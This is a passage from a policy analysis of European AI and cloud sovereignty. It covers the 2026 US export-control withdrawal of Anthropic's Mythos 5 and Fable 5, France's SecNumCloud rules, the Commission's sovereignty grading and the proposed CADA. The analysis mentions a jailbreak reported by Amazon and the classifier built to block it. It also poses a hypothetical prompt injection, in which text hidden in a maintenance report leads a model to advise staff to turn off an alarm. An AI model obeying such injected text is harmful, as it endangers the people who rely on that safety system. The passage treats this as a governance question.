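Access returned in stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). These were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Their foreign employees could also use the model, as could Anthropic's. On 30 June, after 18 days, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic said in its announcement that it was still working with the government to extend Mythos 5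 to more partners, including international ones.

Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier for Fable 5. Classifiers are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. The new one stops the technique described in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless programming requests. Researchers at the Commerce Department's testing centre examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

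Lutnick's letter of 30 June lists three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Anthropic also promised officials computing power for government research and early access to its most capable models. Spencer Fane points out that the department reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. The letter sets no criteria for doing so and gives neither Anthropic nor its customers a right to notice or appeal. Lutnick wrote publicly that the government had spent the two weeks ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with American interests, which is unlikely to reassure a foreign ministry that uses it.

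The order also affected companies that had received no order. At the government's request, OpenAI initially limited its new model GPT-5.6 to partners whose names it had shared with officials. An executive order of 2 June had made pre-release government review voluntary, but Kessler told Congress that companies now knew the department had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow that process. Europeans may therefore wait longer for a new American model even without a formal order.

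### Hosted models and customers' own copies

Because no customer held the weights, one instruction to Anthropic quickly ended every customer's access. The same central control let the company apply its new classifier to all Fable 5 users when the model returned. Officials cited safety as the reason for the withdrawal. Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, finds it ironic that Europeans denounced the intervention as American overreach when Europe itself has advocated interventions of this kind, although he criticises the secrecy and haste.

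These events show little about copies that customers hold. A bank in Milan running Fable 5 on its own isolated machines could have kept using it throughout the 18 days. But the order might have kept the bank from getting the new classifier, and the bank could also have run the model without any classifier. The bank's independence would have done little harm if Anthropic was right about the jailbreak, but if Sacks was right, a dangerous model would have stayed in use and nobody outside the bank could have stopped it remotely.

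### European reactions and the trusted-partner proposal

French politicians across the political spectrum drew similar conclusions from the withdrawal. The MP Philippe Latombe called it a clear case of a kill switch. Jordan Bardella, on the far right, urged support for the French AI developer Mistral, and Jean-Luc Mélenchon, on the far left, spoke of a digital colony of the United States. Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesperson, said the withdrawal further illustrated the need for technological sovereignty, but added that European measures should not discriminate against partners.

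Christakis argues that the export control referred to foreign nationals because that body of law applies to foreigners, and that the wording does not show an intention to harm Europe. Officials had reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily from all users, including Americans. When Anthropic declined, export control was the strongest tool immediately available. Americans lost the models as well. Christakis still considers nationality a poor security filter, since it excluded a French engineer protecting a hospital and did not cover an American criminal.

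His account of the government's aim is persuasive for the first two weeks but less so for the last few days, because from 26 June American organisations could use Mythos 5 again while European ones were still waiting. Europe is dependent whatever the government intended. CEPA's Elly Rostoum concludes that allied governments relying on American models can lose them at once, on one government's decision and with no meaningful recourse. Christakis accepts that the dependence is real but disputes the claim that Europe is better off without such models, because European banks and hospitals need them to find flaws in their own systems before attackers do.

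European leaders first responded by asking for access. The G7, a group of seven large democracies, met at Evian in France from 15 to 17 June, while both models were still unavailable. The leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give other countries access to advanced American models. The partners might be countries or companies, according to a source in Michael West Media's *G7 debate trusted partners access to cutting-edge US AI*, and much of the discussion was with Lutnick. President Macron also discussed options with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026). Stargardter (2026) reports in *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* that Macron expected progress within weeks.

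*G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (techpartner.news, 2026) reports that the leaders' joint statement promised closer coordination and asked officials to study the effects of advanced AI on financial stability, productivity and jobs. The trusted-partner scheme remained under discussion. EU officials later made a similar request, which Chavez takes as a sign that Europeans want governed access to American AI more than independence from it. Such a scheme could exempt a French hospital from the next general ban on foreign users, but the hospital would not have sovereign AI in Virkkunen's sense, because the American government would still decide whom to trust and for how long.

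## What do SecNumCloud and the other sovereignty schemes already in use require?

SecNumCloud, the French cybersecurity agency's qualification for cloud services, is France's attempt to reduce its dependence on US government decisions. A qualified provider must be under European control, keep foreign suppliers away from its customers' data, and be able to keep the service running without those suppliers. EU governments have argued for years over a similar EU-wide certificate without agreeing on one. In October 2025 the European Commission wrote its own grading system for the cloud services that EU institutions buy.

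### SecNumCloud's rules on owners and suppliers

In 2016, France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, published the first version of SecNumCloud for practical use. Version 3.2, *Prestataires de services d'informatique en nuage (SecNumCloud)* (2022), added most of the protection against non-European law, mainly in chapter 19.6.

The provider's registered office, central administration and main establishment must all be in an EU member state. No single shareholder based outside the EU may hold more than 24% of the capital or voting rights, and all such shareholders together may hold no more than 39%. Indirect holdings count, so an American company cannot avoid the caps by buying shares through a Dutch subsidiary. Non-EU shareholders may not have a veto or the right to appoint most of the board.

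These caps prevent an American parent company from controlling the provider, so an American court cannot obtain the data by ordering a parent to hand it over. Even with the caps, the CLOUD Act can bind a European company that does enough business in the United States. ANSSI's rules allow for this possibility by requiring providers to give customers, on request, information for assessing the risk that non-EU law applies to their data.

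Two further rules concern suppliers, one for each of the two European fears. The first protects data. A supplier based outside the EU, or controlled by a company based outside it, must not have the "possibilité technique" (technical ability) to obtain the data in the service, even if it promises not to look. The rule covers customers' files and technical data about customers, such as access settings and the infrastructure's logs. Other provisions require the provider to store and process all of this data inside the EU.

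The second rule protects continuity by requiring the supplier to guarantee the provider "autonomie d'exploitation continue" (continuous operating autonomy), unless the supplier is itself qualified. ANSSI defines this as the ability to maintain the service with the provider's own skills, or with help available from at least two other companies. The definition does not require those companies to be European, so a provider that relied on two American contractors would satisfy its wording, even though one American sanctions order could stop both. ANSSI might well refuse to qualify such a provider, but it would have to interpret the rule as requiring more than the definition states.

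The definition also leaves out updates. Elsewhere, ANSSI requires providers to use stable software that receives security fixes. If an American supplier stopped sending fixes, a qualified service could keep running but would gradually fall below that standard, unless the provider could write the fixes itself or find someone else to.

These rules restrict foreign suppliers' access more firmly than the provider's own. ANSSI warns that SecNumCloud offers only contractual commitments, and no strong technical guarantee, against the provider looking at data on its own system. ANSSI advises customers who want technical protection to encrypt their data with keys they control. That advice is hard to follow with an AI model, because the model has to process users' questions in unencrypted form.

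### Updates, remote maintenance and telemetry

Under SecNumCloud, a foreign supplier can still repair its software, but the cloud provider controls how. Before installing an update, the provider must be able to check that it is genuine and harmless ("authenticité" and "innocuité") and to remove anything suspicious. It does this on separate machines, in a zone isolated from the rest of the system.

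Engineers who have not passed the standard's staff checks may carry out remote maintenance only through a secure gateway, while someone who has passed them watches in real time and can allow or forbid each action. The provider logs what happens and withdraws access afterwards. Day-to-day administration must take place inside the EU, but staff elsewhere may help customers if the provider documents what they can do and supervises them from the EU.

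The provider must also be able to inspect what leaves the system, such as billing information or logs that a supplier wants for investigating a fault, and delete anything that would reveal customers' data. Suppliers can still receive the remaining telemetry.

As a result, a developer can send a corrected version of its model, but the provider decides whether and when to install it. The provider's inspection could also stop an update that a foreign government had ordered, if the provider could recognise it. Recognising such an update is harder for a model than for ordinary software. A digital signature on a new file of weights can show who made it, but inspecting the learned numbers in the file does not reliably reveal how the model will behave.

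### What the audits cover

An accredited evaluation centre assesses the provider against a grid that lists each requirement and the minimum checks for it, according to *SecNumCloud, one of Europe's most demanding security standards*, by the French certification company LSTI. The provider must commission an independent security review before the evaluation and follow a three-year audit programme after it, with at least one audit a year by a firm that ANSSI has qualified for such work.

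Under the programme, auditors check a sample of the machines' configurations and try to break in through administration pages exposed to the internet. For finished applications, they also try to break in through the page that users see. They examine the source code of security functions in software that the provider developed itself. The programme does not require an equivalent examination of a foreign supplier's code, although suppliers must accept compliance audits. A major change to the service requires a new review.

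Providers must also test their plans for keeping the service running in a crisis. The continuity chapter does not require a test of losing the foreign supplier, so a provider can pass without showing how long it could run the service without that supplier. If a service loses its qualification, customers may end their contracts without penalty.

### Who must use qualified services, and which ones exist

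The government's 2021 cloud policy already directed administrations to qualified services for sensitive data. *La norme de sécurité SecNumCloud 3.2 devient obligatoire* (Boero, 2026) reports that an August 2026 order from the prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, made version 3.2 compulsory for the state's most sensitive data on private clouds. The order implements a 2024 law known as SREN, whose cloud rules apply to state administrations, state agencies and some joint public bodies. Compliance remains optional for private companies.

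The order matters because public buyers were slow to move to qualified services. According to a government answer to the Assemblée nationale, cloud sales through UGAP, the central purchasing agency, rose from €52 million in 2024 to €84 million in 2025, and European companies received 69% of the 2025 total. Sales of qualified services rose only from €20 million to €22 million, so their share fell from about 38% to 26%. Not all of this spending involved sensitive data, and the figures do not show how much of it should have gone to qualified services.

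OVHcloud and Outscale were among the first to qualify, and Orange Business followed with its Cloud Avenue SecNum, according to ActuIA. The choice has since widened:

- Cloud Temple holds qualifications for rented computing power and for a platform on which customers run their applications.
- S3NS, which uses Google technology, qualified on 17 December 2025.
- OVHcloud added a public cloud and Numspot qualified its basic infrastructure, as LeMagIT's *SecNumCloud* (2026) reported on 1 September.
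- Ecritel qualified a private cloud and a backup service, according to Boero (2026), in *Ecritel décroche la qualification SecNumCloud de l'ANSSI*, published on 28 September.
- Free Pro, part of the telecoms group Iliad, announced the qualification of its Dedicated Secure Cloud on 1 December, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Free Pro décroche SecNumCloud 3.2 pour son cloud privé* (2026).

Bleu, a joint venture of Orange and Capgemini that offers Microsoft technology, expected to qualify for SecNumCloud in the first half of 2026. It became generally available in October with several dozen services (Clapaud, 2026, *Le cloud Bleu est là*). The launch does not show that Bleu has qualified, so a public buyer would need to see ANSSI's decision.

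### Whether qualification covers an AI model

A model does not automatically become qualified by running on a qualified cloud. ANSSI qualifies a named service rather than a company, and a provider of a qualified service can also sell unqualified ones. Cloud Temple, for example, needed separate decisions for its infrastructure and its application platform. Scalingo, a French company that hosts applications, acknowledges in *Inside SecNumCloud 3.2* that its platform is not qualified even though it runs on qualified infrastructure.

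None of the services listed above is an AI model. ANSSI's *Décision de qualification d'un service* (2025), the decision on S3NS, covers infrastructure, an application platform and tools for running containers (packaged software). It is valid for three years and lists no AI model or finished application. A ministry that wants an AI service from S3NS therefore has to check whether the decision covers it. ANSSI advises customers to insist that the contract describe the service as qualified.

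The consequences for a foreign developer depend on who supplies the model. Suppose a ministry obtains model weights from an American company and runs them on machines rented from a qualified provider. The qualification covers the machines and the people who administer them. The ministry controls the operating system and the applications, including the model. The developer has no link to this copy unless the ministry creates one, but that is because the ministry holds the weights, and it would also be true on the ministry's own computers.

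If the provider instead wanted to offer the American model as part of a qualified service, the developer would be one of its suppliers, and chapter 19.6 would apply. The developer could not have technical access to questions and answers, and the provider would have to be able to continue without the developer. In practice, the provider would almost certainly need the weights on its own machines. An arrangement like the one for Fable 5, in which Anthropic could end all access with one instruction, would not meet these conditions. The developer would lose control of access and possession, and most of its monitoring.

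SecNumCloud would not replace the safety work that the developer could no longer do. ANSSI wrote version 3.2 before ChatGPT existed, with ordinary software flaws in mind. A provider must track technical vulnerabilities and address the risks, which might include a newly discovered jailbreak. But the audits described above test whether attackers can break into the service, not what a model will help its legitimate users do.

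### The dispute over a European certificate

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has drafted an EU-wide certification scheme for cloud services, usually called EUCS. France wanted it to protect against foreign law, as SecNumCloud does. Its reasons were practical as well as political. Under EU law, a European scheme replaces national schemes that cover the same services, so a weaker European scheme could replace SecNumCloud.

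A leaked draft adopted much of the French position. At its top two levels, services would have had to keep data in the EU and be controlled by staff or companies there "to mitigate the risk of non-EU interfering powers", according to TechRadar's *The EU is making it harder for US cloud giants*. The location requirement would mainly have protected data, while the control requirement would also have helped protect continuity of service, because a foreign parent that does not control a service cannot retrieve its files or order it to shut down.

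Supporters of such rules pointed to a gap in existing law. According to an article in Global Security Mag, the EU's Data Act requires providers to guard non-personal data against unlawful foreign access, but there is no common way for them to prove compliance. The article also cites a 2021 letter in which Andrea Jelinek, then chair of the European Data Protection Board, asked ENISA for a certification level with strong guarantees against foreign access. The Commission warned in 2020 that dependence on foreign clouds left the EU "vulnerable to external threats", according to *EU Cloud Certification at an Impasse*, a paper by the German think tank cep.

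Industry critics also opposed the sovereignty requirement, as seven governments had in 2022. They said it would be costly for software companies as well as the large American clouds, because many software companies have built their products around services that only one cloud offers. One critic in ITPro's *‘Big three’ cloud providers face business overhaul to continue EU operations* called a compulsory European majority owner a "ridiculously high barrier" and proposed keeping sensitive data away from the cloud companies' non-EU employees and auditing the separation. This would be cheaper and might work reasonably well for protecting data, but it would not help ensure continuity of service.

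A 2024 draft of the scheme dropped the ownership and control requirements, but the dispute continued, and the EU had still not adopted the scheme when the Commission proposed CADA in June 2026. CADA would address foreign control in legislation separate from the scheme, with four grades of sovereignty for cloud services that public bodies use.

Until there is a common scheme, a provider may need different certificates in different countries. Germany has a catalogue of cloud security controls called C5. The French government told the Assemblée nationale that C5 was not recognised as equivalent to SecNumCloud and that the German system assesses providers differently. A provider with a C5 certificate therefore still needs a SecNumCloud qualification where French law requires one.

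### How the Commission grades a cloud service

The Commission created its own Cloud Sovereignty Framework so that it could buy sovereign services without waiting for EUCS. It assesses bidders on the framework's eight objectives, using their answers first to exclude bids and then to rank those that remain.

The Commission decides which bids to exclude by giving each one a Sovereignty Effectiveness Assurance Level, or SEAL, from 0 to 4 on each objective. The lowest result becomes the overall level, so a bidder with excellent data protection but a fragile supply chain gets the level of its supply chain. The Commission's later guidance explains the upper three levels, and the following table lists its data and continuity requirements separately.

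| Level | Protection of data | Protection of continuity |
|---|---|---|
| SEAL-2 | The customer fully controls its data, including encryption, location and deletion | The service continues after a break with its technology supplier, but without updates or security patches; exposure to export controls is "limited" |
| SEAL-3 | Non-EU law cannot apply; the provider records logs in the EU, in real time | Continuity is fully guaranteed; export controls cannot affect member states |
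| SEAL-4 | Nobody can alter the logs, and European teams audit them | No critical dependence on non-EU suppliers; export controls cannot affect international institutions either |

SEAL-2 explicitly addresses the loss of patches, which SecNumCloud's definition of autonomy leaves open. The European Commission also asks separately about "maintenance autonomy", the ability to "develop, test, and apply security patches independently of non-EU vendors". A provider that can only install Google's patches has less of this autonomy than one that can write its own. SEAL-4's protection of international institutions addresses the International Criminal Court's situation, but no current provider is likely to reach that level.

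To rank the remaining bids, the Commission calculates a score out of 100. For each objective, it divides the bidder's points by the maximum available and multiplies the result by a weight:

- 20% for the supply chain
- 15% each for strategic control, operations and technology
- 10% each for legal exposure, data and AI, and security
- 5% for environmental sustainability

A bidder with half the available supply-chain points would thus add 10 points to its total. The Commission explains that legal exposure counts for less than the origin of parts because the tender already has substantial legal and security safeguards. The weights still favour industrial policy to some extent. For instance, the strategic objective includes investment and jobs in the EU, which do not stop an American order.

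The guidance calls for "EU design AI" at SEAL-3. But it also advises authorities to focus the SEAL assessment on critical services, and its minimum list of these consists of computing, storage, networks, security, identity management and critical platform services, without naming AI. A cloud's grade therefore covers a particular model only if the buyer has declared that model service critical.

The assessment also relies heavily on bidders' own declarations. The European Commission asked 43 questions, 19 of them covering every technical layer of the service, to uncover dependencies on subcontractors and their suppliers. It acknowledges that checking the declarations took its staff considerable effort, and it wants more standard questions and evidence. It concluded that SEAL-4 is not a realistic standard today, because European clouds depend on foreign chips and other hardware, and suggested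 relaxing the level at least temporarily.

### The €180 million tender

The Commission first used the framework in a tender for up to €180 million of cloud services over six years, announced on 10 October 2025 in *The Commission moves forward on cloud sovereignty* (European Commission, 2025). Bidders had to reach at least SEAL-2. On 17 April 2026 the Commission chose four offers. Three reached SEAL-3: one from Post Telecom of Luxembourg with OVHcloud and CleverCloud, one from STACKIT of Germany, and one from Scaleway of France. The fourth, led by Proximus of Belgium, reached SEAL-2. It combines S3NS's Google-based cloud with services from Clarence and the French AI developer Mistral.

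The Next Web's *EU awards its €180 million sovereign cloud contract to four European providers* (2026) took the Proximus award as a sign that non-European technology can count as sovereign under sufficiently strict governance. The Commission agrees, but places such technology at the "minimum level" required. S3NS holds France's full qualification, but it is part of an offer that received the Commission's lowest passing grade. These results are compatible because ANSSI decides whether a service passes, while the Commission also grades how much the service still depends on its foreign supplier for future development. ANSSI's rules allow foreign technology if the supplier cannot reach the data or stop the service.

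The European Commission's announcement, *Commission advances cloud sovereignty through strategic procurement* (2026), blurs this difference by saying that all the winners mostly use European technologies and "cannot be blocked by a non-EU third party". For the Proximus offer, this can be true only in the sense that nobody outside the EU can switch the service off directly. By the Commission's definition, a SEAL-2 service remains under the "indirect control" of non-EU companies and would stop receiving patches if they withdrew. After some months with unrepaired flaws, an EU agency might have to disconnect the service for its own safety.

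The announcement also calls SEAL-3 providers immune to supply-chain disruption from outside the EU. That claim is hard to reconcile with the Commission's admission about chips. A provider with enough machines in its data centres could keep operating for a while under a ban on new processors, but it could not replace broken ones indefinitely or expand to run larger models.

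## What would the proposed EU Cloud and AI Development Act require of foreign software?

The Cloud and AI Development Act would extend this grading from one tender to almost all the cloud services that European public bodies buy. For sensitive services, providers would have to block any feature through which a foreign company could disrupt its software from abroad. For the most sensitive services, they would also have to show that no foreign company controls how the software develops or who repairs it. The rules would not distinguish between a developer that switches off a model on the US government's orders and one that does so because the model is dangerous.

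### Who and what the act covers

The sovereignty rules would apply to public bodies in the member states and to EU institutions. Every two years, each government would identify the public activities that use cloud services and help preserve public order, in fields such as defence, policing, energy and health. It would then assign each activity a Union assurance level of 2, 3 or 4. All other public activities would need a service at level 1, the lowest. A body that had to change provider as a result would have at most 12 months to move.

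Public bodies could depart from these rules in exceptional cases, for instance if compliance would be disproportionately expensive or if no recognised service could supply what they need. A shortage of recognised services is quite likely in AI. For example, a cybersecurity agency might find that only an American company sells the best available model for finding software flaws. The agency could then buy that model outside the system of levels, provided its tender was not so narrow that it ruled out reasonable alternatives.

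Private companies may make the same assessment but do not have to. The Commission could later require companies in critical sectors, such as banks and energy suppliers, to make it and to reduce the risks they find.

Under Recital 10 of the European Commission's proposal, on-demand access to an AI system that someone else hosts and operates counts as a cloud service. The service includes only the delivery of the AI system, not the system itself or its underlying model. The Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026) likewise treats AI systems as products, which the EU's AI Act already regulates.

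The levels generally do not apply to a model on the customer's own machines. CADA takes its definition of a cloud service from a 2022 cybersecurity directive, which describes a service that lets customers administer an elastic pool of shareable computing resources on demand, with broad remote access. A ministry that buys a file of weights and loads it onto its own server is not buying such a service. It is less clear whether the levels apply if a supplier installs and runs a private cloud on the ministry's premises, because the directive also recognises private clouds.

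CADA would therefore do nothing about remote switches in models that customers run themselves. None of the four levels would prevent a ministry from buying an American model that contacts a licence server in California every morning and stops working if it gets no reply.

One part of the act does apply to on-premise models. Public bodies buying innovative cloud services or AI systems would have to give bidders some credit for strengthening the European technology industry. The Commission suggests a maximum of 15 points out of 120. An American model might score lower on this criterion wherever it runs, but the criterion may not decide the contract.

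### The four assurance levels

The European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) set out the criteria. A provider must meet the rules for its own level and every lower level.

| Level | Expected share of public use cases | Can a foreign company control the provider? | Main rule on foreign software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | Yes | No rule on remote features |
| 2 | 20% | Yes, if it cannot reach the data or disrupt the service | Block disruptive remote features, audit security code, plan a migration |
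| 3 | 9% | No, unless the Commission has recognised its home country | As at level 2 |
| 4 | 1% | No | No foreign control over development and repairs |

At level 1, the provider must be established in the EU, and its machines and customers' data must normally stay there. Providers assess their own compliance. The European Commission says the large American cloud companies generally already have services that would qualify.

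Level 1 contains no general protection against a cutoff. It mentions operational autonomy only for technical support that a provider outsources to companies outside the EU. If a city council used Fable 5 through a level 1 service, another order like Lutnick's could end the council's access without the provider breaching any criteria.

At level 2 and above, an independent auditor examines the service and reviews it every year. The provider chooses and pays the auditor, who must not have audited it under these rules in the previous ten years. A national authority then decides whether to recognise the service, and authorities in other member states have 60 days to object. Once recognised, the service can compete for contracts at that level throughout the EU.

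The European Commission expects joint ventures between European and American companies to qualify at level 2. A note in the annexes suggests that they might qualify at a higher level. The passage refers to level 3 and then states that a joint venture with a foreign company "can qualify for this level". The meaning of "this level" may determine whether S3NS, which uses Google technology and has a French majority owner, could sell to the police at level 3.

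The rules for subcontractors add another uncertainty. Suppose a European cloud company passes customers' questions to a model running on an American developer's machines. At level 2, the developer would probably count as a subcontractor, since it has a contract with the provider and helps to deliver the service. It would need an establishment and machines in the EU, and it would have to be unable to disrupt the service. At levels 3 and 4, however, the definition covers only subcontractors that may need access to classified or sensitive information. A developer whose model handled only questions without such information might therefore avoid the ban on foreign control. CISPE's *Europe Takes a Tentative Step Towards Strategic Autonomy* (2026), a statement from a trade body for European cloud companies, complains of loopholes for subcontractors.

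The expected shares are rough estimates from discussions with three public authorities, which represented about 200 of an estimated 6,400 contracting bodies in critical sectors. The Commission checked these estimates against the French system, whose designers thought about 10% of public uses needed more protection than SecNumCloud offers. They intended SecNumCloud for a fifth to a quarter of the rest, or roughly 20% of all public uses.

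The percentages are also shares of uses, not of money or computing power. In the Commission's example of a water company, payroll, accounting and stock management are separate uses that might need only level 1, while the systems that monitor the water and respond to incidents would need a higher level. A single critical system could use more computing power than all the office software together. The estimate does not address AI specifically.

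### What the software rules would block

At levels 2 and 3, the main software rule applies when a company outside the EU provides, owns and licenses the software, even if the cloud provider is entirely European. The cloud provider must have controls that "block any remote features" through which someone could seriously interfere with the service or stop it. The rule expressly covers updates. A similar rule covers open-source software from any country.

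This would rule out a command that let the developer disable the software from abroad, and probably also a licence check that stopped the software when a foreign server did not respond. Updates would remain lawful, but the provider would have to control them. Evidence for auditors would include test reports and procedures for checking every software update for disruptive remote features.

The other criteria limit what else a foreign developer can do:

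- **Monitoring:** customers' data must stay in the EU, including telemetry, unless the public body explicitly asks otherwise.
- **Learning from misuse:** from level 2, nobody may use data generated by the service to train an AI system that a foreign company operates.
- **Support:** from level 2, all technical support must start and take place in the EU. From level 3, outside companies that give support must also be free of foreign control.

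The rule on training would affect safety work. If officials or intruders found a new jailbreak in an American model on a level 2 service, the developer could not use the recorded conversations to train a better classifier. It would have to reproduce the problem with its own examples. The annexes also contradict themselves about whether the records could leave Europe. One criterion lets the public body authorise a transfer, while another forbids moving data generated by the service outside the EU "in any case".

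At level 3, the American developer's engineers could not help, even from an office in Paris, because their employer would be under foreign control. The developer could still supply a corrected version, but the provider's staff would have to install it and deal with any faults themselves.

Providers would also need independent auditors to examine the source code of the foreign software's security-relevant components, and a migration plan in case the supplier fails or a foreign government imposes restrictions. The European Commission wants them to name an alternative product, or at least one that can keep basic functions running, and to test the switch. This goes further than SecNumCloud, which does not require providers to test the loss of a foreign supplier.

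A migration plan would help if a developer withdrew a model for safety reasons, as well as in a political cutoff. If a hospital can move to a second model within a day, the first developer can withdraw a dangerous model without stopping the hospital's work. The second model may be less capable, and staff may have to rewrite instructions they had adapted to the first, but the developer keeps the power to stop its own product, which it loses if remote features are blocked.

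### A political cutoff and a safety withdrawal

At level 2, a foreign-controlled provider must also prevent any disruption of the service, degradation of its quality, or access to customers' data "by a third country or by a legal entity established in a third country".

 The wording covers foreign companies as well as foreign states, and it makes no exception for safety.

Under a separate condition, the foreign owner must not be able to make the provider apply sanctions, embargoes or equivalent measures, unless they are legitimate under EU or national law. A provider could therefore apply the EU's sanctions against Nayara Energy but not American sanctions against a judge in The Hague. Lutnick's order to Anthropic would probably count as an equivalent measure.

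Suppose a Dutch water authority uses an American model, hosted at level 2 by the developer's Dutch subsidiary, to help staff respond to incidents. If the US Commerce Department told the parent company to cut off foreigners, which is the case the Commission had in mind, the subsidiary would have to keep the service running.

Suppose instead that researchers find that text hidden in a maintenance report can make the model advise staff to turn off an alarm. The parent company in California wants to suspend the model for three days while it trains a correction. The same condition requires the subsidiary to prevent the suspension, because the parent is established outside the EU and the suspension would disrupt the service.

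The parent could still send the corrected version to the subsidiary, whose staff could test and install it. But a customer might say that a correction degraded the service's quality if it had an effect like that of Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5, which blocked more harmless programming requests than the old one. The developer could reply that recital 10 excludes the model from the service, so changing the model does not degrade the service. That argument is plausible for a correction but weak for a withdrawal, because a withdrawal ends delivery, which recital 10 includes in the service.

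The subsidiary could also suspend the model on its own initiative, because the criteria restrict foreign control over the provider but do not forbid the provider from stopping a dangerous service. CADA would therefore move the emergency decision to Europe, where the people making it might know less about the flaw than the developer. An auditor might also find it hard to tell whether the subsidiary had decided for itself or followed its parent's wishes.

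Covering companies makes sense because governments usually interrupt services through them. American officials reportedly asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily before they ordered it to restrict access. If CADA exempted every withdrawal that a company called a safety measure, a government could ask the company to call a political cutoff a safety measure.

A narrower exemption could avoid this problem, for example by allowing a suspension once a European authority had confirmed the danger. The sanctions condition is somewhat similar, since it allows foreign measures that are legitimate under European law. The draft has no such exemption for safety withdrawals, although other EU laws may require a developer to correct or withdraw a dangerous product.

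### Proof that a provider cannot comply

Annex III lists the evidence auditors should ask for. A foreign-controlled provider should show that it is "unable to comply, legally, technically and operationally" with any request to access customers' data, disrupt the service or degrade its quality. It should also show that it will tell the public body about any such request, confirm that it has refused, and keep a record of requests from foreign governments and companies.

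Taken literally, this means the Dutch subsidiary should log its parent's safety warning as a request to disrupt the service, inform the water authority and refuse the request. The water authority would at least learn of the danger and could itself stop using the model. Annex III is only indicative, so an auditor could accept other evidence, but it contains no instruction to treat safety requests differently.

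Legal inability is difficult to prove when an American parent controls the provider, because an American court can order the parent to use that control. The European Commission lists methods that companies now use, including separate machines, encryption keys that only the customer holds, employment contracts that forbid European staff to take foreign instructions, and independent boards that review foreign requests. It thinks American companies could reach level 2 without a European partner if they can demonstrate that no foreign interference is possible. Yet the Commission also writes in its proposal that the European versions these companies now sell do not solve the problem of foreign law. Auditors would have to decide how much further a provider must go. The law firm William Fry concludes in *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans*, published on Mondaq, that a provider's chances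 depend less on its engineering than on its corporate structure and home country.

### Control over repairs at level 4

At level 4 a provider must show that no foreign state or company has "effective control" over the design, development, maintenance and evolution of its software. Effective control includes the ability to materially influence which faults get repaired, how security problems are fixed, and whether the product continues to exist.

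American software under an ordinary licence would fail this test if only the American company could repair it. A European provider might pass with open-source software that Americans wrote, but it would have to show that its own engineers could maintain a separate version, because a legal right to change code is of little use without people who understand it.

At levels 2 and 3, a foreign developer may remain the only organisation able to correct a model, although it cannot install the correction or stop the model. At level 4, someone in Europe must be able to make the repairs. This is safer for a customer with a dangerous model, provided the European engineers are as good at finding and fixing its flaws as the people who trained it.

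### Whether a model's weights count as software

These rules apply to software, which CADA defines as the part of an electronic information system that consists of computer code. The definition comes from the Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 EU law on the security of digital products.

Weights fit this definition poorly because they are numbers that a separate program reads and uses to carry out calculations. That program is plainly code, as are licence checks and the programs that pass requests to a classifier. Recital 10 excludes the underlying model, which also suggests that the Commission did not mean to regulate weights here, and a source-code audit of weights would make little sense.

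Model weights could also be read as software components, because they determine what the system does, much as code does in an ordinary program, and a developer can change the system's behaviour completely by replacing them. Recital 10 defines a cloud service but does not settle what counts as a software component inside one. Annex III also calls for documents from providers describing their AI models, though the purpose is to check how providers use customers' data.

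At levels 2 and 3, whether weights count as software makes little difference to remote shutdown. A file of weights cannot receive remote commands, so any off switch would be in the surrounding code, which the rules cover either way. At level 4, the classification matters a great deal. If weights are software, the provider would need a model that Europeans can maintain. Otherwise, a defence ministry could use an American model on a level 4 service, even though only its American developer could retrain it properly. The Commission could settle the question with one sentence in the definitions.

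### Why hardware is outside the criteria

Annex II expressly excludes hardware. The machines must be in the EU, but they can use chips designed by an American company. This avoids a problem in the Commission's own tender, where dependence on foreign chips made the highest grade unattainable.

The exclusion leaves even level 4 providers dependent on American processor exports. Providers also depend on the programs that operate the chips, and the rules cover these because they are software. Nvidia develops and maintains the programs that its processors need. On a strict reading, an AI service that used Nvidia's processors could not reach level 4, because an American company would have effective control over essential software. The European Commission says that some new European services offer full control over their software, but only for some types of cloud service, and it does not say whether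 these include AI.

### The exception for recognised countries

Under Article 18 of the proposal, the Commission could allow companies from certain foreign countries to apply for level 3. The annexes cite Article 19 for this rule, but that article deals with self-assessment at level 1, so the citation is evidently a numbering mistake.

To qualify, a country must satisfy six conditions:

- The EU has formally found that it protects personal data adequately.
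- Its powers over cloud providers do not conflict with EU safeguards for non-personal data.
- It has no measures that compel providers to disrupt services or apply sanctions, unless European law accepts those measures.
- It has no measures that impede the supply of state-of-the-art technology.
- Its market is open to European cloud providers.
- It gives European providers equivalent access to its public contracts.

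The United States would fail several of these today. Its government can use emergency powers to make a provider stop serving someone, and Lutnick's order impeded the supply of state-of-the-art models for 18 days. The Commission would also have to consider that the EU's finding on American data protection covers only companies that have joined the 2023 agreement.

Allies with better relations might also have difficulty qualifying. The Commission discussed its plans with Britain, Japan and Switzerland while preparing the proposal, and all three have sanctions laws that bind their own companies. The Commission would have to decide whether a country fails merely because it has such laws, or only if it might use them in ways that European law rejects. The first reading would exclude almost every country, while the second would require the Commission to predict how future governments will act,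 which many Europeans got wrong about the United States.

A provider from a recognised country would still have to show that its owner could not access the data or disrupt the service. The Commission could suspend a country's recognition if its laws changed. There would be no exception at level 4.

### Progress in Parliament and the Council

CADA was still a proposal in late 2026. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must agree on the text before it becomes law. *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026), a law-firm analysis from Inside Global Tech, predicted in June that the sovereignty levels would be one of the main points of conflict between the Parliament and the Council.

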